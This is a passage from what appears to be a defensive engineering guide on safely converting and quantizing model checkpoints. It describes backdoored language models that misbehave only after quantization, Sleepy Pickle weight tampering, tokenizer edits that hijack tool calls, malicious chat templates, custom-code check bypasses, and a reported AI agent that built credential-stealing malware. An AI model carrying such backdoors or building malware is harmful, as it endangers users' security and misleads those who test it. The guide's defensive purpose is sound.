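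### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Quantization can also activate behavior that an attacker has hidden in the weights. In the worked example above, every weight from 0.04 to 0.06 rounds to the same stored number. Two models whose weights differ only within such ranges can behave differently at full precision but become the same model when quantized. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

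Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on simpler quantization methods, for which an attacker can calculate exactly the range within which each weight rounds to the same number. In k-quants the scale depends on all the weights in a block, so calculating the exact ranges is impractical. Egashira and colleagues showed that estimated ranges are enough. They trained a model to misbehave, then retrained it to behave well while keeping its weights within these estimates, so that they would probably round to the same numbers.

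The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with Q4_K_M, a 4-bit k-quant that gives some layers more bits. The first three rows each show a separate attack, and the last row shows how the model from the first attack did on a general knowledge test.

| | Unmodified model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
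| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Score on MMLU | 65.9 | 65.7 | 64.6 |

At full precision, the first attacked model looks safer than the unmodified one, and this might attract users. A single attacked model could also target nine k-quant types at once. After quantization, only 11% to 44% of the code it generated was free of detected flaws, depending on the type.

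A lossless conversion preserves this attack, and the tensor comparison passes because the copied tensors match the originals. General benchmarks don't reveal it either, since the MMLU score falls by only about one point, as it might after any quantization.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on translation models. At 16-bit precision, the models translated military messages from English to Ukrainian without confusing friends and enemies. After quantization, one of them swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. The messages were artificial, which may have made the attack easier. Whether the attack survived depended on the quantization method and the model, not just the number of bits. A clean test of an 8-bit version is therefore weak evidence that a 4-bit version is safe, whichever 4-bit method produced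 it.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization can disrupt the attack. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, this restored the security of the generated code, but the right amount of noise differed tenfold between two models, and too much made the model worse. Newer proposals try to repair the quantized model. *ReQOR* (2026) uses the full-precision model as a reference because its calculations are still harmless in such an attack. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes subtracting the change caused by quantization from the weights.

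An in-house team can also test the quantized model against the full-precision one. It should give both versions the same prompts, drawn from the work the model will do, and look for changes in behavior as well as in scores. For a coding model, the team should run a security scanner on the code that both versions write. Ordinary questions would quickly expose a model that mentions McDonald's in most of its answers, but an attacker could limit the misbehavior to rare topics that no test covers, so the publisher's reputation still matters when an organization plans to quantize a model.

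### Keeping the steps separate

For a float32 checkpoint that staff will run as a 4-bit GGUF file, the order would be:

| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| Convert the checkpoint to safetensors in float32 | Bitwise comparison with the original |
| Write a GGUF file, still in float32 | Bitwise comparison, after applying the converter's renaming and reordering |
| Quantize that file to 4 bits | Repeat run of the quantizer, then output, task and behavior tests against the float32 model |

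The team should keep the verified float32 copy and make every smaller version directly from it, because rounding twice can give a different result from rounding once. For example, 1 + 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻¹² (about 1.00415) rounds up to 1.0078 in bfloat16, since it is just over half a step above 1. Casting it to float16 first drops the 2⁻¹² and leaves 1 + 2⁻⁸, which is exactly half a bfloat16 step above 1. Converting that to bfloat16 gives 1, because ties normally round to the even value.

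Each version of the model needs its own registry entry, with the tool version, the settings and the test results. Approval of the float32 model shouldn't extend to the others.

Staff can also quantize a model without creating a new file. *AGENTQ* (2026), which extends these attacks to AI agents that use tools, notes that Transformers, vLLM and similar programs can quantize a model as they load it, with a single setting. Someone who loads an approved safetensors file in 4-bit this way is running a model that nobody has tested. The organization can prevent this by locking the loading settings along with the file, and by offering a tested 4-bit version to those who need it.

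## Parts of a model that cannot be converted

A safetensors file can hold all of a language model's weights, but to work, the model also needs code for its calculation, a tokenizer and usually a chat template. Publishers often leave files from training in the repository too. A part is convertible if tensors and plain settings (numbers, text, true-or-false values, and lists or tables of these) can represent it without losing what the user needs.

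The answer depends on the user. Someone who only runs a model can do without its training records, but someone who wants to resume an interrupted training run can't. If a part fails the test, the organization has four options:

- drop it, if no user needs it
- rebuild it from trusted code, such as a library's own implementation
- express it in a declarative format, which describes the part with operations or types from a fixed list
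- keep it in isolation, so that staff use it only through a sandboxed service

### Custom model code

The two-layer model from the first section replaces negative values with zero between its layers. Suppose its first layer produces 3 and −2, and its second layer adds them. The output is 3 with the replacement and 1 without it. A program that includes the replacement and one that omits it would both load the same thirteen weights without an error.

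A setting can supply the missing information if the library already implements the operation. For example, the word "relu" in a configuration file is enough to specify that activation function. A new kind of attention has no name that the library recognizes, so its author has to publish code.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) contained custom code. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two smaller sites. The number of such repositories created on Hugging Face each month grew from dozens in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

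These figures probably include some models that also run without the custom code, because any repository containing a file with a common name such as `__init__.py` counted. But 64.4% of the Hugging Face group generate text. An organization that uses only recent language models may rarely see a pickle but still encounter custom code.

The best option is to replace the author's code with a trusted implementation of the same architecture. Once Transformers includes an architecture, users need only the tensors and settings. The team can run the author's code once in a sandbox and compare its outputs with the library's, using a tolerance set as in the previous section.

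If no trusted implementation exists, an engineer can review the author's code and copy it into an internal package. Transformers lets a program register its own model classes, so staff can load the model without turning on `trust_remote_code`.

The review is often manageable. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files and found that 67,009 of them, or about one and a half per repository, could run while a model loads. Their kind of trace can miss code that a program selects while it is running, so the reviewer should delete the files it did not flag instead of assuming that they never run.

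Automated checkers can point the reviewer to suspicious lines. In code on Hugging Face, the checker Semgrep reported 1,737 cases of unsafe loading, mostly involving pickle, and 517 cases of code that could run text as a program. Another, Bandit, reported 3,803 unsafe downloads from Hugging Face. Many of these may be harmless, but model code that opens a pickle defeats the purpose of the conversion, and model code that downloads another file can bring in something nobody has reviewed.

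Exporting to ONNX is another option, although the exporter has to run the code first. If neither a rewrite nor an export is practical, the model can stay in a sandbox that has no internet access or credentials and that accepts inputs and returns outputs.

### Configuration files that select code

Most of a model's `config.json` is plain settings, such as the number of layers. It can also have an `auto_map` entry, which Transformers uses to find the Python files in the repository that define the model's classes. A pipeline that copies `config.json` unchanged keeps the reference to the author's code.

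ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes an attack of this kind that the security company JFrog discovered. On 24 November 2026, a new account published a fake Llama model whose `auto_map` pointed to malicious Python files. If a user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, the files ran before Transformers read any weights. They collected keys and passwords from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

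The repository also had two malicious pickles, which PyTorch's restricted load would have blocked. But five hours later the same account published another model that had no weights, so there was no pickle to convert. Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built and uploaded the models, so similar repositories may be easy to produce. This agent did make a mistake, however, and leaked its own keys when it tested the code on itself.

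In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied malicious configuration files as a separate threat. The safest approach is to write a new configuration file containing only approved entries, such as the architecture's name, the layer sizes and the vocabulary size. Removing only `auto_map` would leave in place any other entry that a future flaw might make dangerous.

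### When the custom-code check fails

Keeping `trust_remote_code` off is sensible, but it works only if the library checks the setting before running any code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described three flaws that let code bypass this check in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month.

Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first downloaded the configuration and stopped if it found custom code that the user hadn't approved. It then downloaded the other files, reread the configuration from disk and imported any custom code without repeating the check. Code that appeared only in the second stage therefore ran without approval.

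| Flaw | What the check missed |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | A file called `None.py`. When the user hadn't asked for a custom pipeline, the loader turned Python's empty value, `None`, into a file name and imported that file |
| CVE-2026-45804 | A change to the repository between the two downloads, a gap of about 0.3 seconds |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Code from a second repository, and custom code used with a local copy of a model |

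The `None.py` attack was hard to notice because the file could also provide a normal pipeline, so the model still worked. The timing attack required luck, but the owner of a popular repository could have repeatedly made a malicious change for short periods and affected a small share of downloads.

The local-copy flaw is the most relevant to an in-house registry. The custom-code check was part of the download function, which Diffusers never called for a model in a local folder. If a company had copied a whole repository to a shared drive and replaced every pickle with safetensors, staff who loaded that copy would have had clean weights but, unlike people who downloaded the original, no custom-code check. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026), the bypass worked even if the user had explicitly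 set `trust_remote_code=False`.

Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code, which closed all of these routes. Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in Transformers. After a user approved a repository's code, some loading functions could fetch a newer version. Transformers printed a warning but still ran the new code. This flaw is another reason to save the exact version an engineer reviewed.

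*Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a note from CERT/CC, a vulnerability center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another problem in Transformers, affecting versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. If a repository had its own text-generation script, Transformers saved the script to the user's disk before asking for permission. It didn't run the script without permission, but it left the file on disk if the user refused. CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load might run the saved code if it uses the same cache folder.

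No patch was available when CERT/CC published the note on 1 September. The note advises users to avoid using the affected function with untrusted repositories and to clear the cache periodically. A converter that starts each job on a fresh machine has no old cache to clear.

A pipeline can avoid most of these problems by assembling each release in an empty folder and adding only the verified safetensors file, the new configuration and the other parts that someone has reviewed. Copying the repository and deleting the dangerous files would require knowing which files are dangerous, and before 2026 probably nobody would have included `None.py` among them.

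### Tokenizers and preprocessors

A tokenizer can usually be converted to a non-executable format, but it can still be dangerous. In many repositories it is a JSON file, `tokenizer.json`, whose vocabulary maps pieces of text to ID numbers. The model receives and produces only these numbers, and the tokenizer turns the model's output back into text.

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, May 2026), from HiddenLayer, shows that an attacker can change the command a tool receives by editing one vocabulary entry. The test used Microsoft's Phi-4 language model, set up to call tools. In Phi-4's vocabulary, ID 3973 stands for `ls`, a command that lists files. Divyanshu replaced that text with a command that deletes a file. When a user asked for a list of files, the model produced 3973 as usual, but the tool received the deletion command.

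Two other edits were just as small. One changed the text that follows "https" in a web address, which sent the model's requests through an attacker's server. The other changed the closing bracket at the end of a tool call, so that a second, hidden call followed every legitimate one. In a demonstration, the hidden call sent the machine's passwords and keys to an outside server.

None of these edits changed the weights, so the tensor comparison would pass. The attack works with safetensors, ONNX and GGUF models. It still works after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning doesn't create a new vocabulary.

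An organization should compare the tokenizer with a trusted copy, normally the one from the model's original developer. For a fine-tuned model, that is the base model's tokenizer. A program can decode every ID with both copies and list the differences. Authors often add new entries legitimately, and an engineer can review those by hand, but a change in what an existing ID means should normally lead to rejection. The rest of the file needs the same comparison, because it can contain rules that alter text before or after the vocabulary lookup.

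A new model has no trusted copy, so the engineer can search its vocabulary for entries that contain web addresses, commands or pieces of tool calls. A careful attacker might choose something less obvious. GGUF files include the vocabulary with the weights, so a team should build these files from the tokenizer it has reviewed.

Some repositories have a tokenizer written in Python. The team can often rewrite it as a `tokenizer.json` and check the conversion by encoding a large sample of text with both versions, running the original in a sandbox. Token IDs are whole numbers, so the two outputs should match exactly.

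Preprocessors prepare images or sound for a model. A typical image preprocessor resizes the picture, subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides the result by a standard deviation. The image size, mean and standard deviation are plain settings that a standard library can apply. A preprocessor with its own Python code needs the same treatment as custom model code.

### Chat templates

A chat template can be converted if it only adds fixed text before and after each message. For two speakers, four pieces of text describe the whole format. Many templates do more, such as inserting tool descriptions or removing the model's earlier reasoning. These need loops and conditions, so they remain small programs.

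Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that a malicious template can change a model's behavior without changing its weights or training, as in the GGUF campaign of November 2026. The template in JFrog's fake Llama model went further and tried to break out of Jinja, the template language, to run code. ThreatRoundup explains that Transformers blocks this by processing templates in a restricted environment, but servers that use ordinary Jinja don't.

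Even in a restricted environment, a chat template can add harmful instructions to the prompt, so an engineer should read it or replace it with the original developer's version. The serving software should ignore any other template. For the strictest control, the team can rewrite the template as an ordinary function and compare the outputs of the two on a set of test conversations.

### Pickled scikit-learn models

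scikit-learn users often save an estimator, which is a trained model or a data-processing step, as a pickle. The pickle contains Python objects, but the useful information in many of them is a short list of numbers.

A pipeline might predict from a machine's temperature whether it needs repair. The first step subtracts 50 and divides by 10, and the second is a logistic regression with a coefficient of 2 and an intercept of −1. At 60 degrees, the first step gives (60 − 50) / 10 = 1, and the second gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Four numbers and the names of two standard steps fully describe this pipeline. A static reader that supports NumPy arrays can extract the numbers and names, and the team can use them to set up new estimators from its own copy of scikit-learn.

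Decision trees need an additional check. scikit-learn stores a tree as a table in which each row contains a test and the positions of the two possible next rows. If a row in a malicious file's seven-row tree points to row 1,000,000, scikit-learn may read outside the table and crash. The converter should reject any position that isn't in the table.

A pipeline that calls its author's own Python function can't be converted this way. An engineer has to rewrite the function, or review it and add it to an internal package.

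XGBoost's JSON format holds everything needed for predictions, but Digregorio and colleagues note that it leaves out some training settings, such as the maximum tree depth. XGBoost's developers recommend a pickle to users who need those settings. An organization can avoid the pickle by listing the settings in a separate text file.

### skops and its security record

skops is a format for scikit-learn models that Hugging Face introduced in 2022. A skops file is a ZIP archive with a JSON description of the Python objects in the model. The loader has a list of types that it trusts. Before loading a file, the user can ask for all the types in it that are not on the list, and approve them one by one. In the documentation's example, a search over XGBoost models, skops reports three such types.

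The skops format covers most scikit-learn estimators and many NumPy and SciPy functions, but not functions that the model's author wrote. It also doesn't solve the extraction problem, because the `skops convert` command loads the original pickle in the ordinary way. The documentation warns users to run the command only on files they absolutely trust, so running it on an untrusted file requires the full isolation described earlier.

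The loader has had several serious flaws. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues found the first three in the table, and skops' *Changelog* lists the other two.

| Fixed in | Flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | The check covered an object's type but not the attribute that the loader fetched from it, so a harmless-looking type could lead to code execution |
| 0.12 | The check examined a function's full name, but the loader ignored part of it and called a different function |
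| 0.13 | A tool for writing model descriptions opened any file that wasn't a ZIP archive as a pickle, without a warning |
| 0.15 | A file could make the loader call a NumPy function of its choice while the list of untrusted types stayed empty |
| 0.15 | The `skops update` command trusted every type in a file |

In three of these cases, the loader did something other than what the user had reviewed, much as in Diffusers, and in the other two it bypassed the review entirely. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working attacks for the two flaws fixed in 0.12 to Hugging Face, the site labeled both files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

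Version 0.15 also removed scikit-learn's tree types from the default list of trusted types, because of the crash described above. Users who load tree models now have to approve these types themselves, but approving a type doesn't validate the numbers inside it.

The skops developers consider the loader ready for production but tell users to load files only from sources they trust. skops is a good way for an organization to store estimators that it has rebuilt itself. Loading a skops file from a stranger calls for the same precautions as a restricted pickle load, including a current version of skops and a sandbox.

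ONNX is the stricter alternative, but according to scikit-learn, it doesn't support every estimator, and the original Python object can't be recovered from the converted model. skops is therefore better for people who need to inspect or retrain the estimator.

### Optimizer state and training settings

People who only run a model can drop everything in this group. Fine-tuning doesn't normally need these files either, because it starts with a new optimizer. They matter mainly to a team that wants to resume someone else's training run.

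Optimizer state is mostly convertible. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weight, and one of their squares. The thirteen-weight example model would have 26 of these averages, plus a count of training steps. For GPT-2 small, the averages would take up about 995 MB, twice as much as the weights. A safetensors file can hold the averages and the step count, and a JSON file can hold the learning rate and similar settings.

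The difficulty is that PyTorch's optimizers usually identify tensors by number, so the example's file would refer to tensors 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead of `l0.weight` and so on. The converter has to get the order from the model's source code and use it to write the full names. If it swaps two tensors of the same shape, training will continue with the wrong averages and no error message.

A scheduler, which changes the learning rate during training, often needs only a few numbers. Some schedulers use a Python function that the author wrote. PyTorch doesn't save ordinary functions with the scheduler's state, so the team has to recreate the function from the training script.

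Transformers also saves its training settings in a pickle called `training_args.bin`. If the organization wants a record of how the model was trained, a static reader can copy the values to a text file. Staff shouldn't use the text file directly in a new training run, since some values are folder paths or refer to outside services.

### Metadata in distributed checkpoints

When many machines train a model together, PyTorch can save a distributed checkpoint, in which each process writes its own part of the weights. A separate file, `.metadata`, records where each part belongs. This file is a pickle, but the weights are hard to assemble without it, so a converter can't simply drop it.

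The contents are plain data. If two processes each saved one row of `l0.weight`, the metadata would contain the following:

| Piece | Starts at row, column | Shape | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0, 0 | 1 × 4 | File, position and length |
| Second row | 1, 0 | 1 × 4 | File, position and length |

A static reader can extract these facts and join the rows. It should check that the pieces don't overlap and that they fill the whole tensor. Here, two pieces of four numbers each fill a 2 × 4 tensor. In PyTorch's default layout, each piece is a small PyTorch archive, which the reader can open like any other checkpoint.

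PyTorch's tool for merging these checkpoints is risky with untrusted files because its standard reader has opened `.metadata` with Python's ordinary unpickler, which `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` doesn't restrict. A team should check whether its version still does this, and run the tool only in a sandbox. The team can also ask the publisher for an ordinary checkpoint, which takes little effort to produce.

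### Treatment for each part

| Part | Why it resists conversion | Best available treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Custom model code | A new calculation has no name that a setting could refer to | Use a library's own implementation, or a reviewed copy in an internal package. Otherwise export to ONNX or keep the model in isolation |
| Model configuration | Some entries select code | Write a new file with approved entries only |
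| Tokenizer vocabulary | It converts fully, but one changed entry can alter the output | Compare every ID with the original developer's copy |
| Tokenizer or preprocessor code | It is a Python program | Express it as standard settings and compare the results |
| Chat template | It may need loops and conditions | Use a reviewed template in a restricted environment |
| Standard scikit-learn estimator | The pickle contains Python objects | Copy the numbers into a new estimator, then save it with skops or ONNX |
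| Pipeline with the author's own functions | The functions are Python code | Rewrite or review the functions |
| Optimizer state | It identifies tensors by number instead of by name | Drop it, or save it as safetensors and JSON with full names |
| Scheduler state | It may depend on a function that isn't in the file | Drop it, or recreate the function from the training script |
| Saved training arguments | They are a pickled object of a library's own class | Drop them, or keep a text copy as a record |
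| Distributed checkpoint metadata | It is a pickle that the converter needs to assemble the tensors | Use a static reader, or ask the publisher for an ordinary checkpoint |

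## What a converted file guarantees

When its conversion bot proposed a new file to a model's owner, Hugging Face described the file as "equivalent" to the original but "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it". This promise covers only what happens when someone loads the file. People can easily read it as the broader claim that a model in safetensors format is safe to use, which is true only if everything in the table is true.

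| What has to be true | Does conversion ensure it? |
|---|---|
| Loading the file runs no code from it | Yes, apart from bugs in the loader |
| The file holds the numbers that the publisher stored | Only if the converter copied them correctly, which the team has to check without running the original's code |
| Those numbers make a well-behaved model | No |
| The configuration, tokenizer, chat template and model code are harmless | No, each needs its own review |
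| Users load this file and run its numbers unchanged | No, this depends on the registry and the loading software |

### Behavior trained into the weights

A lossless conversion copies the publisher's weights, including any hidden behavior that the publisher trained into them. According to HiddenLayer, altered weights could, for example, let someone past a face recognition system or generate disinformation. Some attacks stay dormant until someone quantizes the model, so even good tests of the verified copy can miss them.

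Evidence about the model's behavior has to come from the publisher's reputation and from tests on the work the model will do. Conversion makes those tests more useful if everyone in the organization runs the same verified file, because one set of results then applies to every user. If a problem appears later, the team also knows which file to withdraw.

### Weights that change during loading

In June 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* described an attack called Sleepy Pickle. The attacker adds code to the pickle of a checkpoint with harmless weights. When someone loads the file, the code changes the model in memory and leaves the file on disk unchanged.

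In one demonstration, researchers calculated a small change to the weights of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The change made the model claim that drinking bleach cures the flu, without affecting its other knowledge. The researchers then added code to the model's file that applied the change during loading. The code increased the file's size by less than 0.1%.

Trail of Bits didn't test converting such a file, but the result follows from how the attack works. Suppose a checkpoint stores the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the added code changes the 4 to 9 as soon as the tensor is in memory.

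| How the converter reads the checkpoint | Numbers in the new file | Check against a second full load | Check against the stored bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Passes | Fails |
| Restricted load | No file, because the loader rejects the added call | – | – |
| Static reader that continues past the call | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Fails | Passes |

Converting through a full load therefore makes a temporary change permanent. It saves the altered number in a format that staff regard as safe and leaves out the code that changed it. Checking the result against a second full load passes the altered file and fails the correct one. Tensor names, shapes and file sizes don't reveal the change either.

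If Sleepy Pickle alters the weights during a full load, the converted file will contain the altered weights, and comparing them with the bytes stored in the original checkpoint would expose the change. Trail of Bits warns that a static comparison can't detect Sleepy Pickle, which is true of the original checkpoint because its weights on disk match a clean copy.

A static reader would record the digests of the stored numbers and the names of the functions that the pickle calls. In a Sleepy Pickle file, the digests would match those of the clean model, but the list of functions would include one that can run arbitrary Python code. Rebuilding a tensor never needs such a function, so the team should reject the checkpoint even if the reader can continue past the call.

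A clean conversion doesn't prove that the original checkpoint is harmless. The GPT-2 XL attack checked the computer's time zone before changing anything, so a full load on a server outside the targeted time zone could have produced clean weights. The same checkpoint would still have been dangerous on a laptop in the targeted time zone.

Two other demonstrations replaced the model's functions instead of its weights. One recorded users' private data and revealed it when the input contained a secret word. The other added malicious links to summaries of web pages. A safetensors file can't hold functions, so conversion would remove both changes, even if the converter fully loaded the original checkpoint.

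An attacker could also make the change to GPT-2 XL before saving the checkpoint, without adding any code. Every loading method would then return the same altered weights, and every comparison would pass. The drawbacks for the attacker, according to Trail of Bits, are that anyone who downloads the model could notice its behavior and that the attack reaches only people who choose that model. By contrast, Sleepy Pickle can use a pickle that isn't a model to alter other models loaded alongside it. But the simpler attack is harder for a conversion pipeline to catch because the file contains no suspicious call.

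### Whose conversion to trust

A team can get a safetensors file from the model's publisher, from a third party such as Hugging Face's bot, or from its own pipeline.

Using the publisher's file requires trusting only the publisher, and a dishonest publisher could have altered the weights in the pickle just as easily. The publisher can also save the file directly from the training program, without creating a pickle. Converting the same publisher's pickle in-house would duplicate an existing file, while taking staff time, exposing a machine to possibly hostile code and risking new errors.

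In-house conversion is therefore unnecessary when the publisher saved the model in safetensors. More publishers will probably do so. According to Hugging Face's *Models*, safetensors was the default for uploads in Transformers 4, but publishers could turn it off. The edition for version 5.10.1 no longer lists that option.

But it isn't always obvious who made a file. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 repositories that existed before the release of safetensors in September 2022 and were still changing in 2024. They found 418 commits (saved changes) that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these accepted a proposal from Hugging Face's conversion tool. So for older models, the tool usually made the safetensors file in the publisher's repository. Newer models weren't in the sample and probably differ. The repository's commit history normally shows where a file came from.

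The bot has several advantages. People have used the conversion tool on 35,094 repositories. Its script is public, so others can inspect the method and repeat the conversion. The bot can convert models whose publishers have lost interest, and any hostile code runs on Hugging Face's machines instead of the organization's. A small team without a sandbox is much safer using the bot's file than fully loading the pickle on a laptop.

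The drawback is that one fault or intrusion can affect many models. The service used a full load until Hugging Face changed the script, so the checkpoint's code, or someone who had hijacked the service, could have altered the weights in a file converted before then. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in one Google model with 3.8 million downloads a month whose owners had accepted the bot's file, but couldn't rule it out for other models.

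A team that converts checkpoints in-house knows which revision it converted, how it opened the file and what it left out, and it can repeat the conversion if a tool turns out to be faulty. But if its pipeline relies on a full load and has no independent check, the converted file is weaker evidence of the publisher's weights than a safetensors file that the publisher saved directly.

Once the team has compared the converted file with the original, without running the original's code, it matters much less who did the conversion. If every tensor matches the stored bytes, the bot's weights are as good as weights the team converted itself.

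### Whether files in one repository match

No published study seems to have compared the tensors in pickle and safetensors files across many repositories, so the available evidence is indirect. Casey and colleagues cite a discussion in which Hugging Face's developers confirmed that the conversion tool checked the model's outputs but not its hidden states, the values passed between layers. Matching outputs for a test input are good evidence that the copy is correct, but weak evidence for weights the input doesn't use, such as those for most words in the vocabulary.

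The hosted service also left outdated safetensors files in place, which is probably a more common cause of mismatches than tampering.

A team can decide what to do from the files it finds:

| Files in the repository | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Safetensors from the publisher, no pickle | Use the safetensors file |
| Safetensors from the publisher, and a pickle | Use the safetensors file, and compare the two if the team relies on test results from the pickle |
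| Safetensors from the bot, and a pickle | Compare them with a static reader, and use the safetensors file if they match |
| A pickle, and a proposal from the bot that the publisher hasn't accepted | Convert in-house, or compare the proposed file with the pickle first |
| A pickle only | Convert in-house |

The cases in the third and fourth rows are common. Across all years, 83.5% of the conversion tool's proposals were still open when Casey and colleagues collected them, and publishers had merged 13.9%. Many publishers may never have looked at the proposals, so an open one doesn't mean the publisher found a fault.

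Files from the publisher or the bot still need the structural checks described earlier, and the team has to review the tokenizer and other parts as it would for an in-house conversion.

### The conversion record

Each released model should have a record of where it came from and what the pipeline did to it. The table gives an example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Repository name and exact commit ID |
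| Input digests | SHA-256 of every downloaded file, including those the converter didn't use |
| Who made the safetensors file | In-house pipeline |
| Load method | Restricted load, with one extra class that two named engineers approved |
| Functions and classes in the pickle | The full list from a static scan |
| Tool versions | Converter 2.3, PyTorch 2.10.0, safetensors 0.8.0 and the digest of the sandbox's disk image |
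| Output digests | SHA-256 of the new file and of each tensor |
| Dropped entries | `b.weight`, tied to `a.weight`; `epoch`, a number the model doesn't need |
| Verification | The program and version, what it compared and the result |
| Other parts | Digests of the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, with the reviewers' names |
| Approved use | The Transformers version and number type that the team tested |

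The load method is easy to leave out of a conversion record, but it matters when someone finds a flaw in a loader. PyTorch 2.10.0, for example, fixed a serious flaw in restricted load. A team that had recorded each model's load method and PyTorch version could list the models it converted by restricted load with an earlier version and reconvert only those. After reading about Sleepy Pickle, it could search for every model that went through a full load.

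The pipeline should then sign the whole record with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record has not changed since. Because the record contains the digest of the safetensors file, they can also detect changes to the weights.

If only the weights were signed, someone with write access to the registry could change "full load" to "static reader" in the record, or attach an old approval to a new tokenizer, and the signature would still be valid.

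The process that publishes the model should request the signature after its final check. The machine that converts the checkpoint must not have access to the signing key, or hostile code in the checkpoint could sign its own output. The record should be a separate file, because writing the safetensors file's digest into that file would change the digest.

A signature has no effect unless something checks it, so the organization's loading tool should verify the signature, compute the digests of the files it is about to open, and stop if any differ from the record. A valid signature confirms who issued the record and that the files match it, but not that the model behaves well.

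### Keeping the originals away from users

If one employee opens the original checkpoint, colleagues can lose the protection of conversion too. The second part of Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes Sticky Pickle, a pickle attack that copies itself. When someone loads the file, its code changes how that Python process saves pickles. If the person then fine-tunes the model and saves it as a pickle, the new file also contains the attack, even though the organization created it.

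Trail of Bits demonstrated Sticky Pickle, malicious code that copies itself into the fine-tuned version of a compromised model, but reported no real cases. Each copy can look different, so a list of known malicious hashes wouldn't identify them. The code can also reach other models and training data on the same computer. Saving the fine-tuned model as safetensors would keep the copying code out of the new file, but any changes to the weights would remain.

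Casey and colleagues found that 394 public repositories, or 98.7% of those that had adopted the converted file, still had the old PyTorch file. An internal mirror that copies entire repositories would therefore give staff both files.

It is better to encrypt the restricted storage than to delete the original files. If only the pipeline and the security team can open the originals, anyone else who copies one by mistake can't load it. Deletion would also prevent this, but the publisher might remove the public copy before the team needs it again.

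### When the loader opens another file

The Transformers library can open a pickle even if the user hasn't asked for one. Its usual loading function, `from_pretrained`, uses safetensors files "if they're available", according to Hugging Face's *Loading models* as of September 2026. If the folder contains only a pickle, the function can open that instead. This could happen if an upload is incomplete or a file in the registry is misnamed.

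Transformers 4 normally falls back to a restricted load, since its reference lists `weights_only=True` as the default. But a user can turn that setting off, and even a restricted load reads numbers from the pickle that nobody has checked. According to the same reference, Transformers 4 didn't use safetensors if the safetensors library wasn't installed and the user hadn't chosen a format, so on a computer with both files it would load the pickle.

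Setting `use_safetensors=True` avoids the pickle but can bring in a different file that nobody has approved. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated* describes what Transformers does if a public repository has no safetensors file:

1. It looks for an open proposal that contains one, and loads that file if it exists.
2. Otherwise, it asks Hugging Face's service to convert the checkpoint.
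3. It waits for the new proposal and loads the file from there.

Code in the Transformers 5 series still has this feature. For public models, it ignores existing proposals that the bot didn't open. Even so, a user who meant to allow only approved files could run a conversion that neither the publisher nor the organization has reviewed.

An organization can prevent this with a few settings:

- Staff load models from an internal folder that contains no pickles.
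- The loading tool sets `use_safetensors=True` and `local_files_only=True`, which stops Transformers from downloading model files.
- Production machines have no access to the public site.

The team should test these settings by putting a harmless pickle checkpoint alone in a folder and confirming that the standard loading command fails. It should repeat the test after each update. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* announced weekly minor releases, so the behavior may change often.

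Transformers can also change the weights after it opens the right file, because it normally converts them to the number type named in `config.json`. If a verified file holds 32-bit numbers but the configuration specifies bfloat16, Transformers rounds the weights in memory, while the file on disk still matches its digest. The team should specify the file's number type when it writes the new configuration.

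By default, Transformers 4 loaded weights as 32-bit numbers, whereas version 5 keeps the type in which the publisher saved them. The same file and command can therefore give slightly different outputs in the two versions.

Transformers version 5 can also reshape, merge and split tensors during loading, for example by joining three attention matrices into one. A correct merge keeps every number, but a bug in this step would alter the model after the pipeline has finished its checks. The team should repeat its output tests before adding a new Transformers version to the record's approved use.
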